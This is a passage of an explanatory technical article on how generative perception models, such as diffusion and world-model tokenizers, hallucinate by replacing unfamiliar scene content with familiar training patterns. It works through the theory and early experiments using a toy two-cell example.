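# How generative perception models turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar objects that are not there

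## What generative perception models are and what it means for them to hallucinate

A generative perception model is a machine-learning system that turns sensor data, such as a camera frame or a laser scan, into a full description or picture of a scene. Where the data leave gaps, the model fills them with patterns it learned in training. Engineers use such models to brighten dark footage for a vehicle or to complete a robot's map of a partly explored building. Filling gaps makes the models useful, but it can also produce a hallucination, which is plausible content in the output that the real scene does not contain.

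Suppose a developer trains a model on street scenes that contain cars, vans and pedestrians but no animals. A car using the model then turns into a lane where a horse stands harnessed to a cart, with nobody near it. The model returns a sharp picture with a delivery van in place of the cart and a person standing in place of the horse. Nothing in the picture looks wrong. Software that uses it to plan the car's route will allow for a pedestrian but not a horse. The pedestrian is a *non-existent agent*, meaning a person, vehicle or game character in the output that has no counterpart in the real scene.

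### From camera frame to picture

In many of these models, an *encoder* compresses the image into a much smaller set of numbers, the *latent code*, and a *decoder* rebuilds an image from that code alone. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a recent example, a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop given an agent's actions. In world models, the encoder and decoder together are called the *tokenizer*. The encoder in this one turns a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 values, into 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. During training, the researchers hid a random share of each frame, up to 90 per cent, and scored the tokenizer only on how well it restored the hidden patches. A network does this well by learning what usually appears next to what. In the lane, the encoder has to represent a horse and cart with a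 code developed for traffic, and the decoder has been trained to draw only traffic.

The *prior* is what a model assumes about likely scenes before it takes the current input into account. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, express its role in medical scanning with Bayes' rule, which in words reads:

probability of the scene given the data = (probability of the data given the scene × prior probability of the scene) ÷ probability of the data

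For example, if the training data make a van 100,000 times as probable as a horse-drawn cart, and a murky frame fits a cart 1,000 times better than it fits a van, the van is still 100 times as probable. If the prior probability of a cart were zero, the cart would remain impossible however clear the frame was. Few perception networks do this calculation explicitly. Bhadra and colleagues note that a network trained end to end gets its prior implicitly from the distribution of its training data and from its architecture.

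A *diffusion model* makes an image by removing noise step by step. During training, developers add noise to real images a little at a time until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 steps for a dataset of simple shapes. If the network starts from pure noise, it produces a new image of the kind it trained on. Perception also needs a correction that keeps the image consistent with the sensor data. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the two operations in a common family of methods. At each step the prior changes the image, and a measurement term then moves the result back towards the data. The prior's change can add invented content, which the measurement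 term does little to correct where the data are weak. In one of the paper's deblurring examples, a standard method added part of a pair of glasses to a face.

Models of this type can already supply images to other software, at least in simulation. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to redraw dark or foggy frames as if they were evenly lit, then run an ordinary object detector on the redrawn frames. On synthetic driving scenes in fog, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.681 to 0.855. In rain, where the detector already did well on the raw frames, redrawing lowered the score from 0.904 to 0.871, which the researchers attribute to generative artefacts. They also saw altered lettering and unnatural textures in some redrawn photographs, and list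 shifted obstacle boundaries and invented navigational features among the risks.

Some designs redraw only part of the scene. *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025) describes SceneSense, a diffusion model that predicts only the parts of a robot's map that the sensors have not observed. SceneSense could put a wall round the corner where there is none, but it would not change the cart in front of the robot.

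### How a detector differs

An object detector has a narrower task and does not generate images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) defines it as a model that takes an image and returns boxes with scores for a fixed list of classes, discarding every box whose score falls below a threshold. Given the horse and cart, it can err by putting a box round the cart and labelling it a van, or by returning no box at all.

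Both errors follow from the closed list. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains that a network forced to choose among known classes will often give an object outside them one of those labels with high confidence. Unlisted objects also count as background during training, so the detector learns to ignore them, as *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) explains for street scenes. Such omissions can be common. Montoya and colleagues report that one detector, trained on a driving dataset, returned no box for 59 per cent of the pictures in a test set meant to contain unfamiliar objects.

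A detector can therefore report a non-existent agent by labeling the horse "person", while a generative model can do so by drawing a person. The detector leaves the photograph unchanged, so a second system or a human can still find the horse in it. A generative model's picture may be all that the next program receives. In the pipeline that Xu and colleagues built, the detector searches the redrawn frame, and if that frame contained a well-drawn person, the detector would be right to box it. The two categories overlap, since researchers also use diffusion models for 3D object detection, as *FMOcc* (2025) notes.

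### What makes an input unfamiliar

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is a kind of input that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) applies this idea to driving, defining a corner case as a new observation that, together with its correct label, has a probability close to zero under the training distribution. The definition does not depend on how odd the scene looks to a person. The paper notes that an earlier taxonomy lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated cars operate only in traffic jams. An input also stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough examples of it, so a horse-drawn cart would be an ordinary input for a model trained on enough of them.

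Unfamiliarity takes several forms, and they affect an image differently:

- A new object, such as the cart, fills one patch of an otherwise normal street.
- A new arrangement puts known objects in an unseen place or number: a car on a roof, or forty pedestrians sitting in the road. Schmidt and colleagues remark that a known object in an odd place is unfamiliar only to a model whose output depends on location.
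- A new sensor or weather condition changes the whole image while its contents stay familiar, as with fog, nightfall or a different lens.
- A rare event, such as a van tipping over, may involve known objects throughout. It unfolds over time, so that a single frame may not reveal it.

Much of the literature uses a coarser division. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) sets it out as two independent axes. *Semantic shift* means new categories appear, and *covariate shift* means familiar categories appear under changed conditions. The horse-drawn cart at noon is a semantic shift. A van at night is a covariate shift for a model trained on daylight. A cart at night is both, so it would be hard to tell which shift caused an error there.

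### Two meanings of hallucination

Papers use "hallucination" for two different failures. Aithal and colleagues use it for output unlike any real data. They count an image x as a hallucination when q(x) < ε, where q(x) is the probability of x under the real data distribution and ε is zero or vanishingly small. Their everyday example is a hand with six fingers. Their models had no photograph to reproduce, so the output could not misreport a scene. By this definition the van and the pedestrian are not hallucinations, because real streets contain plenty of both.

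The other meaning is output that looks like real data but is false for the particular input. Bhadra and colleagues use it to describe false structures that come from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced. Hansen and Wang describe output that is fluent and visually plausible, "yet decoupled from reality". Jin and colleagues give the two failures separate names. Type-I hallucinations are visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the image alone. Type-II hallucinations are details that seem reasonable until someone compares them with the true image.

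That need for comparison makes hallucinations in the second sense hard to detect. A filter that rejects unrealistic pictures may catch the six-fingered hand but will let the van through. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, reports that many of the best-performing models in a public competition for reconstructing magnetic-resonance scans produced hallucinations that standard image-quality scores did not detect. Some of these hallucinations turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) had already warned of one way such errors can arise in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. If a model learns to make its output resemble a collection of scans in which healthy patients are over-represented, the output may not preserve signs of disease.

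In *substitution*, a hallucination in this second sense, a pattern known from training replaces unfamiliar content, as when the cart becomes a van or the lesion becomes healthy tissue. The category is narrower than Type II, which also includes false details added to familiar content. For example, a model can add glasses to a blurred but ordinary face, because a blurred image leaves room for invention whatever it shows.

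### The claim in three parts

Hansen and Wang write that the encoder and decoder project unfamiliar scene structure onto "the closest in-distribution exemplar", as when an unseen maze is reconstructed with the walls of a maze from the training data. They are claiming that the input is unfamiliar, that the output is familiar, and that the output is the *nearest* familiar pattern. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true.

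If unfamiliarity is the cause, models should invent content more often as inputs move away from the training data. Equal rates for carts and ordinary vans would count against this explanation, as would evidence that missing information is the cause instead. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that hallucinations can arise from the measurement itself. When two realistic scenes produce nearly the same sensor reading, the reading isn't enough to determine which one was there, so a model that gives a single detailed answer will sometimes be wrong even if its training data covered both. Fog and darkness are therefore poor test cases, because they make an image unusual and remove information at the same time. A sharp photograph of the cart in daylight would be a much better test.

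Accurate reconstructions of unfamiliar inputs would also be evidence against this part of the claim, at least in its general form. Hansen and Wang report something close to this. Ready-made tokenizers, trained on far larger datasets, reconstructed images from tasks that were new to Hansen and Wang's own model, and did so far better than that model's tokenizer did before further training. This result limits the claim, but it is uncertain by how much, because the ready-made tokenizers' training data may have included similar images.

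The familiarity of the output is easier to check, provided the experimenter can search the training data. Smears, noise and blends of two known patterns (mode interpolation) would all count against the claim that the output is familiar, and the unnatural textures that Xu and colleagues saw do not fit it either. A van body on wooden cartwheels would be a mixed result, because its parts are familiar but the whole is not. Whether an output counts as familiar also depends on how strictly one reads the word. Hansen and Wang's word "exemplar" suggests a strict reading, in which the output matches a particular layout from the training data. On a looser reading, the invented van need only be the sort of van that the training data contain, and evidence for this does not establish the strict reading.

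"Nearest" is the hardest part to test, because the experimenter has to choose a measure of distance before seeing the output. The same training scenes may rank quite differently when compared by pixel values than by latent codes. An experimenter who chose the measure afterwards could probably find one that ranks the returned scene first.

Detectors offer some indirect support. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a zebra mistaken for a horse. Montoya and colleagues sorted unfamiliar objects by their resemblance to the known classes and compared the groups using CLIP, a network that places similar images close together. The detectors located the more similar objects more easily, but also mistook them for known classes more often. They were more likely to miss the less similar objects altogether. If generative models behave the same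 way, the cart's resemblance to a van would explain why the model produced one, and something stranger than a cart might be left out, so that the lane appears empty.

The main alternative to nearness as an explanation is frequency. Under Bayes' rule, a scene's probability depends on both how well it fits the data and how common it is, so a model might return a common van even if its training data held a few tractors with trailers, which look more like the cart. An experimenter could test the two explanations by including a rare object that closely resembles the input and a common one that resembles it less in the training data. If the model then returned the van for carts, cows and fallen trees alike, frequency rather than nearness would explain why it turns unfamiliar inputs into familiar outputs.

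## Theory: why limited training data pulls unfamiliar inputs towards known patterns

Three mathematical arguments predict that a model will turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. The first concerns generators that can produce only a limited set of images, the second concerns the ideal solution to the task used to train diffusion models, and the third concerns sensors that miss part of the scene. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can apply to a model even when another does not.

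A scene with two cells can illustrate all three. Each cell has a brightness, where 0 means empty ground and a higher number means an object. In every training scene the two cells are equally bright, as in (1, 1) or (3, 3), so objects always come in matching pairs. The sensor now faces the scene (4, 0), which has a single object on the left.

### A generator that can draw only certain pictures

Many generators turn a short latent code z into a much larger picture G(z). The set of all pictures that G can draw is its *range*. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, used such a generator to rebuild a picture x from a reading y = Ax + noise, where the matrix A describes the sensor. Their method searches for the code that minimises

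‖A G(z) − y‖²

where ‖·‖ stands for ordinary straight-line distance, and returns the picture that goes with that code. If the sensor registers every pixel, A changes nothing, and a successful search returns the picture in the range that lies closest to the input.

In the two-cell world, the generator has learned G(z) = (z, z). For the input (4, 0), the squared distance is (z − 4)² + z², which is smallest at z = 2. The output is therefore (2, 2), which shows two objects where there is only one. Its distance from the true values (4, 0) is √8 ≈ 2.83. Because the sensor recorded both cells, a program can compute this distance by comparing the output with the input, and a large value could serve as a warning.

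The distance from the true picture to the nearest one in the range is the *representation error*. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it in its treatment of the subject, no method confined to the range can recover exactly a signal that is far from it. A generator that had learned only human faces would have to give a cat facial features of some human kind. Bora and colleagues' main theorem is looser than the slogan "returns the closest picture". For a common type of neural network and enough random measurements, they prove that with high probability the final error is at most

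6 × representation error + 3 × size of the noise + 2 × shortfall of the search

A factor of six is a loose bound. In the two-cell scene, it would allow an error of 17, so the output (4, 4), with an error of 4, would easily satisfy it.

Experiments by Bora and colleagues suggest that much of the error comes from the generator's range. They trained one generator on handwritten digits, with a code of 20 numbers for 784 pixels, and another on celebrity faces, with 100 numbers for 12,288 pixel values. For digits, the reconstructions stopped improving after 100 measurements, and Lasso, an older method with no learned generator, did better once it had more than 500. The researchers then gave the search complete images, so that the range was the main remaining obstacle. For faces, the error per pixel was still 0.020, compared with 0.028 from only 500 measurements. When the target was an image the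 generator had produced, the search recovered it almost perfectly from very few measurements.

These were ordinary digits and faces held back from training. A narrow range therefore distorts familiar inputs too. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) also reports a significant representation error for in-distribution images. To blame a bad reconstruction on an unfamiliar input, one has to show that its error is larger than the model's usual error on familiar inputs.

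Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, explain why the range of a generative adversarial network (GAN) can be especially poor for unfamiliar pictures. In a GAN, a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and the generator learns to fool it, which discourages pictures unlike the training set. Their face dataset contained mostly young people with light skin and no beard or glasses, and in one reconstruction a GAN removed a man's glasses and beard.

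To remedy this, Asim and colleagues used an *invertible* network, in which the code is as long as the picture and every possible picture has exactly one code. The representation error is therefore zero by design, for both cats and faces. They acknowledge the drawback that the network's range also includes every undesired image. A preference replaces the hard limit, because the model still assigns higher probability to some codes than to others. In the two-cell world, an invertible model that receives a full and noiseless reading can return (4, 0).

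*Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that score networks, the basis of diffusion models, also cover the entire space of pictures. The range argument therefore does not apply to a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. It can still apply to one that works on latent codes, because the decoder that turns the finished code into a picture has its own range.

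Some tokenizers keep a *codebook*, a fixed list of codes learned in training, and replace the code for each image patch with the closest one on the list. If the list contained only 0 and 10, a code of 6 would become 10. With 256 patches and 1,024 entries, there are 1,024²⁵⁶ possible combinations, nearly all of them absent from the training data. Because the tokenizer matches each patch separately, the combination it chooses may not be the nearest known scene.

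### The ideal denoiser for a finite training set

For diffusion models the relevant argument starts from the training score, which is the squared difference between a clean image and the network's output for the same image with noise of strength s. The best possible strategy is to output the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, giving more weight to the more probable candidates. When the training set is finite, the only candidates are the training images x₁, x₂ and so on. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write the ideal output for a noisy input x as

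w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s²)

and the weights add up to 1. A training image loses weight as its distance from the input grows, and it loses weight faster when the noise is weak.

Suppose that the training "images" are the single numbers 0 and 10, and the input is 6. The squared distances are 36 and 16, which gives these results:

| Noise strength s | Weight on 0 | Weight on 10 | Output |
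|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.752 | 7.52 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 9.9995 |

With strong noise, the output is a blend close to the average of the training set. The output is almost exactly the nearer training example when the noise is weak, even though the input was much closer to 6 than to 10. The pull does not weaken as inputs become less familiar. For an input of 1,000, the weight on 10 equals 1 to more than 40 decimal places, even at s = 10.

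A diffusion model goes through many such steps as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop. As the picture moves towards one training image, that image gains weight and pulls the picture closer, until the two match. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the result as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. If a perception system added a little noise to a camera frame and let an ideal denoiser clean it, the result would be a frame from the training set.

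The formula also shows that the stronger the noise, the more a training example's frequency matters relative to its nearness to the input. Suppose the training set holds a hundred copies of 0 and one of 10. Every copy contributes its own weight, so at s = 3 the output for an input of 6 is 0.29, down from 7.52 with one copy of each. At s = 1 it is still 9.95. A common van could therefore outweigh a rarer tractor and trailer in the early, noisy steps, even if the tractor and trailer look more like the cart. By the time the noise was weak enough for resemblance to matter more, the picture might already have moved too close to the van.

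All this assumes that the network reaches the best possible score at every noise level and follows the same formula for inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Why trained networks depart from the ideal

A diffusion model that perfectly minimised its training loss could only reproduce its training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) therefore attributes generalisation to imperfect minimisation of that loss.

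The size of the training set strongly affects how much a network memorises. Dodson and colleagues trained networks of the same design on either 1,000 or 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By that test, 92.2 per cent of the images generated by the network trained on 1,000 photographs were memorised, compared with none from the network trained on 50,000. Longer training can bring copying back, but *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that the number of steps this takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a criterion that also includes the size of the network. It hypothesises that a network memorises when storing as many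 training images as its parameters allow would score at least as well in training as the solution that generalises.

With enough training data, it seems to stop mattering which particular images a denoiser was trained on. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) cites earlier findings that two denoisers trained on separate parts of a large dataset become almost identical. The parts share no images, so the networks cannot both be retrieving the nearest image from their own part. This result is hard to reconcile with the strict reading of Hansen and Wang's "exemplar" but compatible with the looser one.

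Even a network that memorises does not behave like the ideal denoiser on new inputs. Dodson and colleagues added noise to held-out photographs and applied a single denoising step. Once s fell below 0.3, the ideal denoiser returned training images in nearly every case. The network trained on 1,000 photographs did so most often at medium noise, in about 26 per cent of cases, and almost never when the noise was very weak. Their explanation is that weakly noised copies of the training images stay close to the originals, so the training score does not measure what the network does elsewhere. The ideal denoiser's formula still gives an answer for an unfamiliar input, but training has not forced the network to match it.

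The network's behaviour there depends largely on its structure. A convolutional network calculates each pixel from a small neighbourhood and uses the same rule everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It compares each patch of the picture with training patches, whereas the unrestricted version compares whole pictures. If the process settles, each pixel matches the centre of the training patch closest in straight-line distance to the patch around that pixel. Trained on one all-black and one all-white image, such a model can make an enormous number of black-and-white patterns.

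Kamb and Ganguli first fitted the patch size to their trained networks, then predicted individual outputs from the same starting noise. For the best network on each of four small image datasets, the median r² between prediction and output was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a garment develop independently. The median r² fell to 0.77 for a network that also had attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image. The ideal denoiser for whole images reached only 0.48 on that network.

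These networks started from pure noise, so there was no scene for their output to misrepresent. If the theory also applies to perception, a model should reconstruct the cart as a mosaic of familiar fragments, which need not form a whole van. The theory also suggests why a model could reproduce some unfamiliar scenes correctly. If a model handled each of the two cells separately and its training data included both 4 and 0, it would return (4, 0) unchanged, because only the combination is new.

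The pull can also be gentler. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) reviews evidence that trained diffusion models resemble the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only linear operations. This filter shrinks a kind of variation more when the training data contain less of it relative to the noise. Suppose that the two cells in the training scenes differ slightly, with a variance of 0.25 in the direction in which one cell brightens while the other dims, and that overall brightness varies so much that the filter leaves it alone. With a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20 per cent, of the difference between the cells, so (4, 0) becomes (2.4, 1.6), which is most of the way to a familiar scene. With a noise variance of 0.01, it keeps 96 per cent and returns (3.92, 0.08), which is close to the original input.

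Researchers still disagree about which cause matters most. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* lists network capacity, dataset size and optimisation biases as competing or complementary explanations. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) emphasises that a trained network smooths over the gaps between known patterns, whereas the ideal denoiser would collapse onto one of them.

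### What the sensor cannot register

Suppose the two-cell sensor now reports only the sum of its two cells, rather than each cell separately. The scenes (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4) then all give a reading of 4. A sensor's *null space* is the set of changes to a scene that do not affect the reading. Here it consists of every multiple of (1, −1), because brightening one cell and dimming the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

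The generator that draws (z, z) now minimises (2z − 4)² and again returns (2, 2). The error is still 2.83, but the residual between the output and the reading is exactly zero, so comparing the two cannot reveal the false object.

Bora and colleagues' theorem requires that clearly different pictures in the generator's range give clearly different readings. They warn that sensors which average neighbouring pixels may not satisfy this condition well. The sum sensor does satisfy it, since (1, 1) gives 2 and (3, 3) gives 6. But the condition only prevents the model from confusing known scenes with each other, so (4, 0) can still have the same reading as (2, 2).

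An invertible model would not help much either. It can represent (4, 0), but if it has learned that cells are usually almost equal, (2, 2) is the most probable scene with a sum of 4. Asim and colleagues prove a related limit for linear invertible models and random measurements. With m measurements, the expected squared error is at least as large as the error of the best possible description of the scene in m numbers. More measurements can reduce this error towards zero, but they cannot reduce a GAN's error below its representation error.

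Bhadra and colleagues split a picture into two parts to separate what the sensor data support from what the prior has added. They use the *pseudoinverse* H⁺ of the sensor matrix H, which converts a reading into the smallest picture that fits it. For the sum sensor, H⁺ divides the reading equally between the cells. The measured part of a picture θ is H⁺Hθ, and the null part is the rest. The scene (4, 0), for example, splits into a measured part of (2, 2) and a null part of (2, −2). In practice, they also include in the null part any detail that the sensor registers too weakly to recover reliably from noisy data.

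They then define two *hallucination maps*:

- The measurement-space map is the measured part of the output minus H⁺y, the picture obtained directly from the reading y.
- The null-space map is the null part of the output minus the null part of the true scene, set to zero at every pixel where the output's null part is zero.

Anyone with the reading can calculate the measurement-space map, but the null-space map requires the true scene, which is normally available only in a simulation or test. For the sensor that reports both cells, the measurement-space map for the output (2, 2) is (2, 2) − (4, 0) = (−2, 2), which shows the missing brightness on the left and the false object on the right. For the same output, the sum sensor's map is (0, 0).

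The null-space map for the sum sensor is also (0, 0), even though the output contains a false object. The output (2, 2) has no null-space component, and in that case the definition counts no hallucination. Bhadra and colleagues chose this rule so that the plain pseudoinverse, which uses no prior, would never count as hallucinating. But in this example, a model that follows its prior happens to produce the same picture as the pseudoinverse, so its false object is not counted. The map works better when the prior gives the output a null-space component. If every training scene had its only object on the right, the model would return (0, 4), and the map would be (−4, 4).

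Separating the maps also helps distinguish false structures that come from the prior from those that do not. In one simulated brain scan, Bhadra and colleagues found a false structure that appeared with all three reconstruction methods they tried. They traced it to noise in the simulated measurements and did not count it as a hallucination.

They also note that a developer can correct measurement-space errors by forcing the output to agree with the reading. This doesn't correct null-space errors, as the alternating updates described by Jin and colleagues help to show. A simple correction towards a sum of 4 adds the same amount to both cells, so if the prior has just made the cells equal, they stay equal after any number of corrections.

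The null-space argument applies when a sensor has lost information, even if training data is plentiful, so it explains little about the cart in a sharp daylight photograph. However, an encoder can introduce a similar loss later. If it gives (4, 0) and (2, 2) the same latent code, the decoder cannot distinguish them. Bhadra and colleagues assume a linear sensor, so their maps do not apply directly to a neural encoder. But the original photograph still exists, so a program can compare it with the output.

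### What "nearest" can mean

Straight-line distance between pixels is only one way to define the nearest known scene. Suppose that the training set contains (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The scene (1, 1) makes up 96 per cent of it and each of the others 1 per cent. The sensor reports both cells, and the input is again (4, 0). Different definitions then give different answers:

| Rule for choosing the output | Output | Pixel distance from (4, 0) |
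|---|---|---|
| Smallest pixel distance | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| Same latent code, if the encoder records the brighter cell | (4, 4) | 4.00 |
| Same latent code, if the encoder records the right-hand cell | (0, 0) | 4.00 |
| Highest probability, with noise of strength 1 in each cell | (1, 1) | 3.16 |
| Nearest known value for each cell separately | (4, 0) | 0 |

Both encoders, paired with a decoder that draws (z, z), rebuild every training scene without error, because the brighter cell and the right-hand cell contain the same number when the cells are equal. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer one encoder to the other, or to an encoder that records the average. On the unfamiliar scene, the brighter-cell encoder duplicates the object, the right-hand-cell encoder removes it, and the averaging encoder returns (2, 2). Bora and colleagues' method searches for the closest picture, but an ordinary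 encoder calculates its code in a single pass, so the range argument alone cannot predict which of these outputs will appear.

The claim that the output is nearest to the input in latent space is also hard to refute. In both latent rows of the table, the output has the same code as the input, so the distance between the codes is zero whatever the picture looks like. Finding that the output is nearest in latent space may therefore describe how the encoder works without explaining why it maps the scene to that code.

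Under a probability model, the answer also depends on the noise. With noise of strength 1, (1, 1) is about 35 times as probable as (2, 2), because its higher frequency outweighs its greater distance from the input. With noise of strength 0.4, (2, 2) is about five times as probable as (1, 1). Better visibility could therefore change which familiar scene the model returns, even if the input is just as unfamiliar.

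The probability of a latent code is a different measure again. Asim and colleagues trained an invertible network on points in a plane and found that some codes the model rated as likely produced unlikely points. Their explanation is that real images fall into separate clusters, while a continuous network has to map the codes between clusters to something. They found that such codes had little total probability, so ranking scenes by the likelihood of their codes would usually work, but it could fail for an input that falls between known types.

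### Limits on realistic reconstruction

More training data would weaken the range argument and bring the denoiser's target closer to the real distribution of scenes, but it would not remove the sensor's limits.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect realism makes the uncertainty of a model's error at least twice the inherent uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty is the spread of possible true scenes once the sensor reading is known, measured by entropy power, a quantity from information theory. A model is perfectly realistic if, for each reading, its outputs follow the same distribution as the true scenes. In the paper's simplest example, the true value and the sensor noise are independent and normally distributed. If both have a variance of 1, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, and perfect realism raises the minimum uncertainty of the error to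 1.

The two-cell sensor illustrates the factor of two. Suppose real scenes with a sum of 4 are always (4, 0) or (0, 4), equally often. A realistic model must output one of them. It is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 5.66, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that always outputs (2, 2) has a mean squared error of 8, but its picture looks like no real scene. Cohen and colleagues also connect their result to other researchers' earlier finding that perfect realism lowers PSNR by at most 3 decibels. PSNR measures how closely two images match, and a loss of 3 decibels corresponds to the same doubling of the squared error.

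This limit applies to familiar scenes as well, so it does not explain substitution by itself. It also disappears when the reading fully determines the scene, because there is then no inherent uncertainty to double. The trade-off therefore cannot explain why a model draws a van over a clearly visible cart.

Some sensors do register a difference, but only faintly. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) shows that a method must be unstable if it recovers two scenes well whose difference is almost in the null space, and that some inputs will produce false positives and false negatives. Suppose the two-cell sensor counts the right-hand cell at 1.01 times its brightness. The readings for (4, 0) and (0, 4) are then 4 and 4.04. A model that recovers both scenes has to turn a change of 0.04 in the reading into a change of 5.66 in the picture, an amplification of about 141. Noise of 0.04 can then erase the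 object on the left and create one on the right.

Iagaru and colleagues extend this line of work to non-linear sensors. They prove that a model can wrongly transfer a detail from one scene to another only if the detail is almost invisible to the sensor. They also show that any model that is very stable, or that fits the readings and varies little between its answers, will produce some small false details. But if a model's outputs are always realistic and always fit the reading, they show that no transferred detail can be larger than the biggest difference between two realistic scenes that could produce the same reading. A developer can estimate this limit from the sensor and a sample of realistic scenes, without knowing the true scene behind a new reading.

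The bound is guaranteed only if the true scene belongs to the set of realistic scenes, and an unfamiliar scene may fall outside it. If the developer takes the equal-cell training scenes as the set, only (2, 2) fits a sum of 4, so the bound is zero apart from noise. But if the true scene is (4, 0), the error is 2.83. Including every scene with non-negative brightness would raise the largest possible difference for that reading to 5.66, the distance between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The guarantee would then cover the unfamiliar scene, but only because the developer had included scenes that were not in the training data.

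## Laboratory tests with very small or artificial training sets

Under the theory, a trained network could respond to an unfamiliar input in several ways. Given the horse and cart, a network trained on street scenes might copy them correctly. It might instead return one street from its training set, with a van in it, or a blurred average of all its streets. It might also blend two known vehicles into something half van and half bus. Returning a stored street would fit the strict reading of Hansen and Wang's claim. To find out which outcome occurs, an experimenter has to know the whole training set, which is easiest when the set is tiny or artificial.

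### Networks trained on one image

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to output whatever image they were given, using a single training image, a handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels. A network can do this perfectly on that image either by copying its input or by ignoring the input and always drawing the 7. Both solutions get the same training score, so the network's design and the training procedure determine what happens to other images. The researchers chose designs that were all capable of copying, then tested the trained networks on other digits, pictures of clothing, simple patterns and noise.

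The output of convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from a small neighbourhood, depended strongly on depth. Networks with up to about five layers copied new images fairly accurately, apart from some flaws at the borders. Networks of intermediate depth returned something like an outline of the input, and a network with 20 layers returned the 7 for every input.

Pictures of the inner layers suggest why. Before training, the random weights of a convolutional network smooth the input image, and after about eight layers its shape is no longer visible. In a seven-layer network, enough of the shape reaches the output for training to restore it. In a 20-layer network, too little does, so the upper layers learn to produce the 7 without using the input's shape. They appear to build the digit inwards from the image's border, because the network applies the same rule everywhere and the border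 is its only cue to position.

In a fully connected network, every output pixel can depend on every input pixel. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single fully connected layer, trained on one image, reproduces the part of a new input that is proportional to the training image and multiplies the rest by the random weights it started with. In the two-cell world, a layer trained on (1, 1) would split the scene (4, 0) into (2, 2) and (2, −2). It would return (2, 2) plus a random transformation of (2, −2), which for a whole image looks like white noise. Deeper fully connected networks returned the 7 instead, even when they were purely linear. A deep linear network can represent essentially nothing that a single layer cannot, so depth must have this effect by changing how the network trains.

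Larger filters made the outputs of five-layer convolutional networks blurrier, and networks with filters that covered the whole image tended to return the 7. Shrinking the training image also made the 7 more likely. Both results fit the paper's proof that a single convolutional layer learns to copy exactly if its one training image contains enough independent patches. For a network with small filters, a single 784-pixel image provides 784 overlapping examples of how to copy a patch. Adding channels had less effect. A five-layer network with 1,024 channels per layer still copied its input, and a 20-layer network with extra channels still drew the 7.

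More data changed the result for some designs. After training on 60,000 digits, the 20-layer convolutional network copied images that were not digits reasonably well. Fully connected networks with one or ten layers handled new digits and blends of digits but could not copy other kinds of image. Training on familiar images therefore does not always lead to familiar outputs. A network can learn copying as a general rule from digits alone if its design favours that rule and it has enough examples.

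The single-image experiment also cannot show whether a network that always draws the 7 is retrieving an example or returning an average. With only one image in the training set, the two are identical.

### Photographs stored as attractors

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, 2019) used training sets large enough to distinguish retrieving one training image from averaging several. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, on 500 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The network was *overparameterised*, meaning it had enough parameters to fit every training image exactly, and they trained it until the error fell below 10⁻⁸. They then fed each output back in as the next input.

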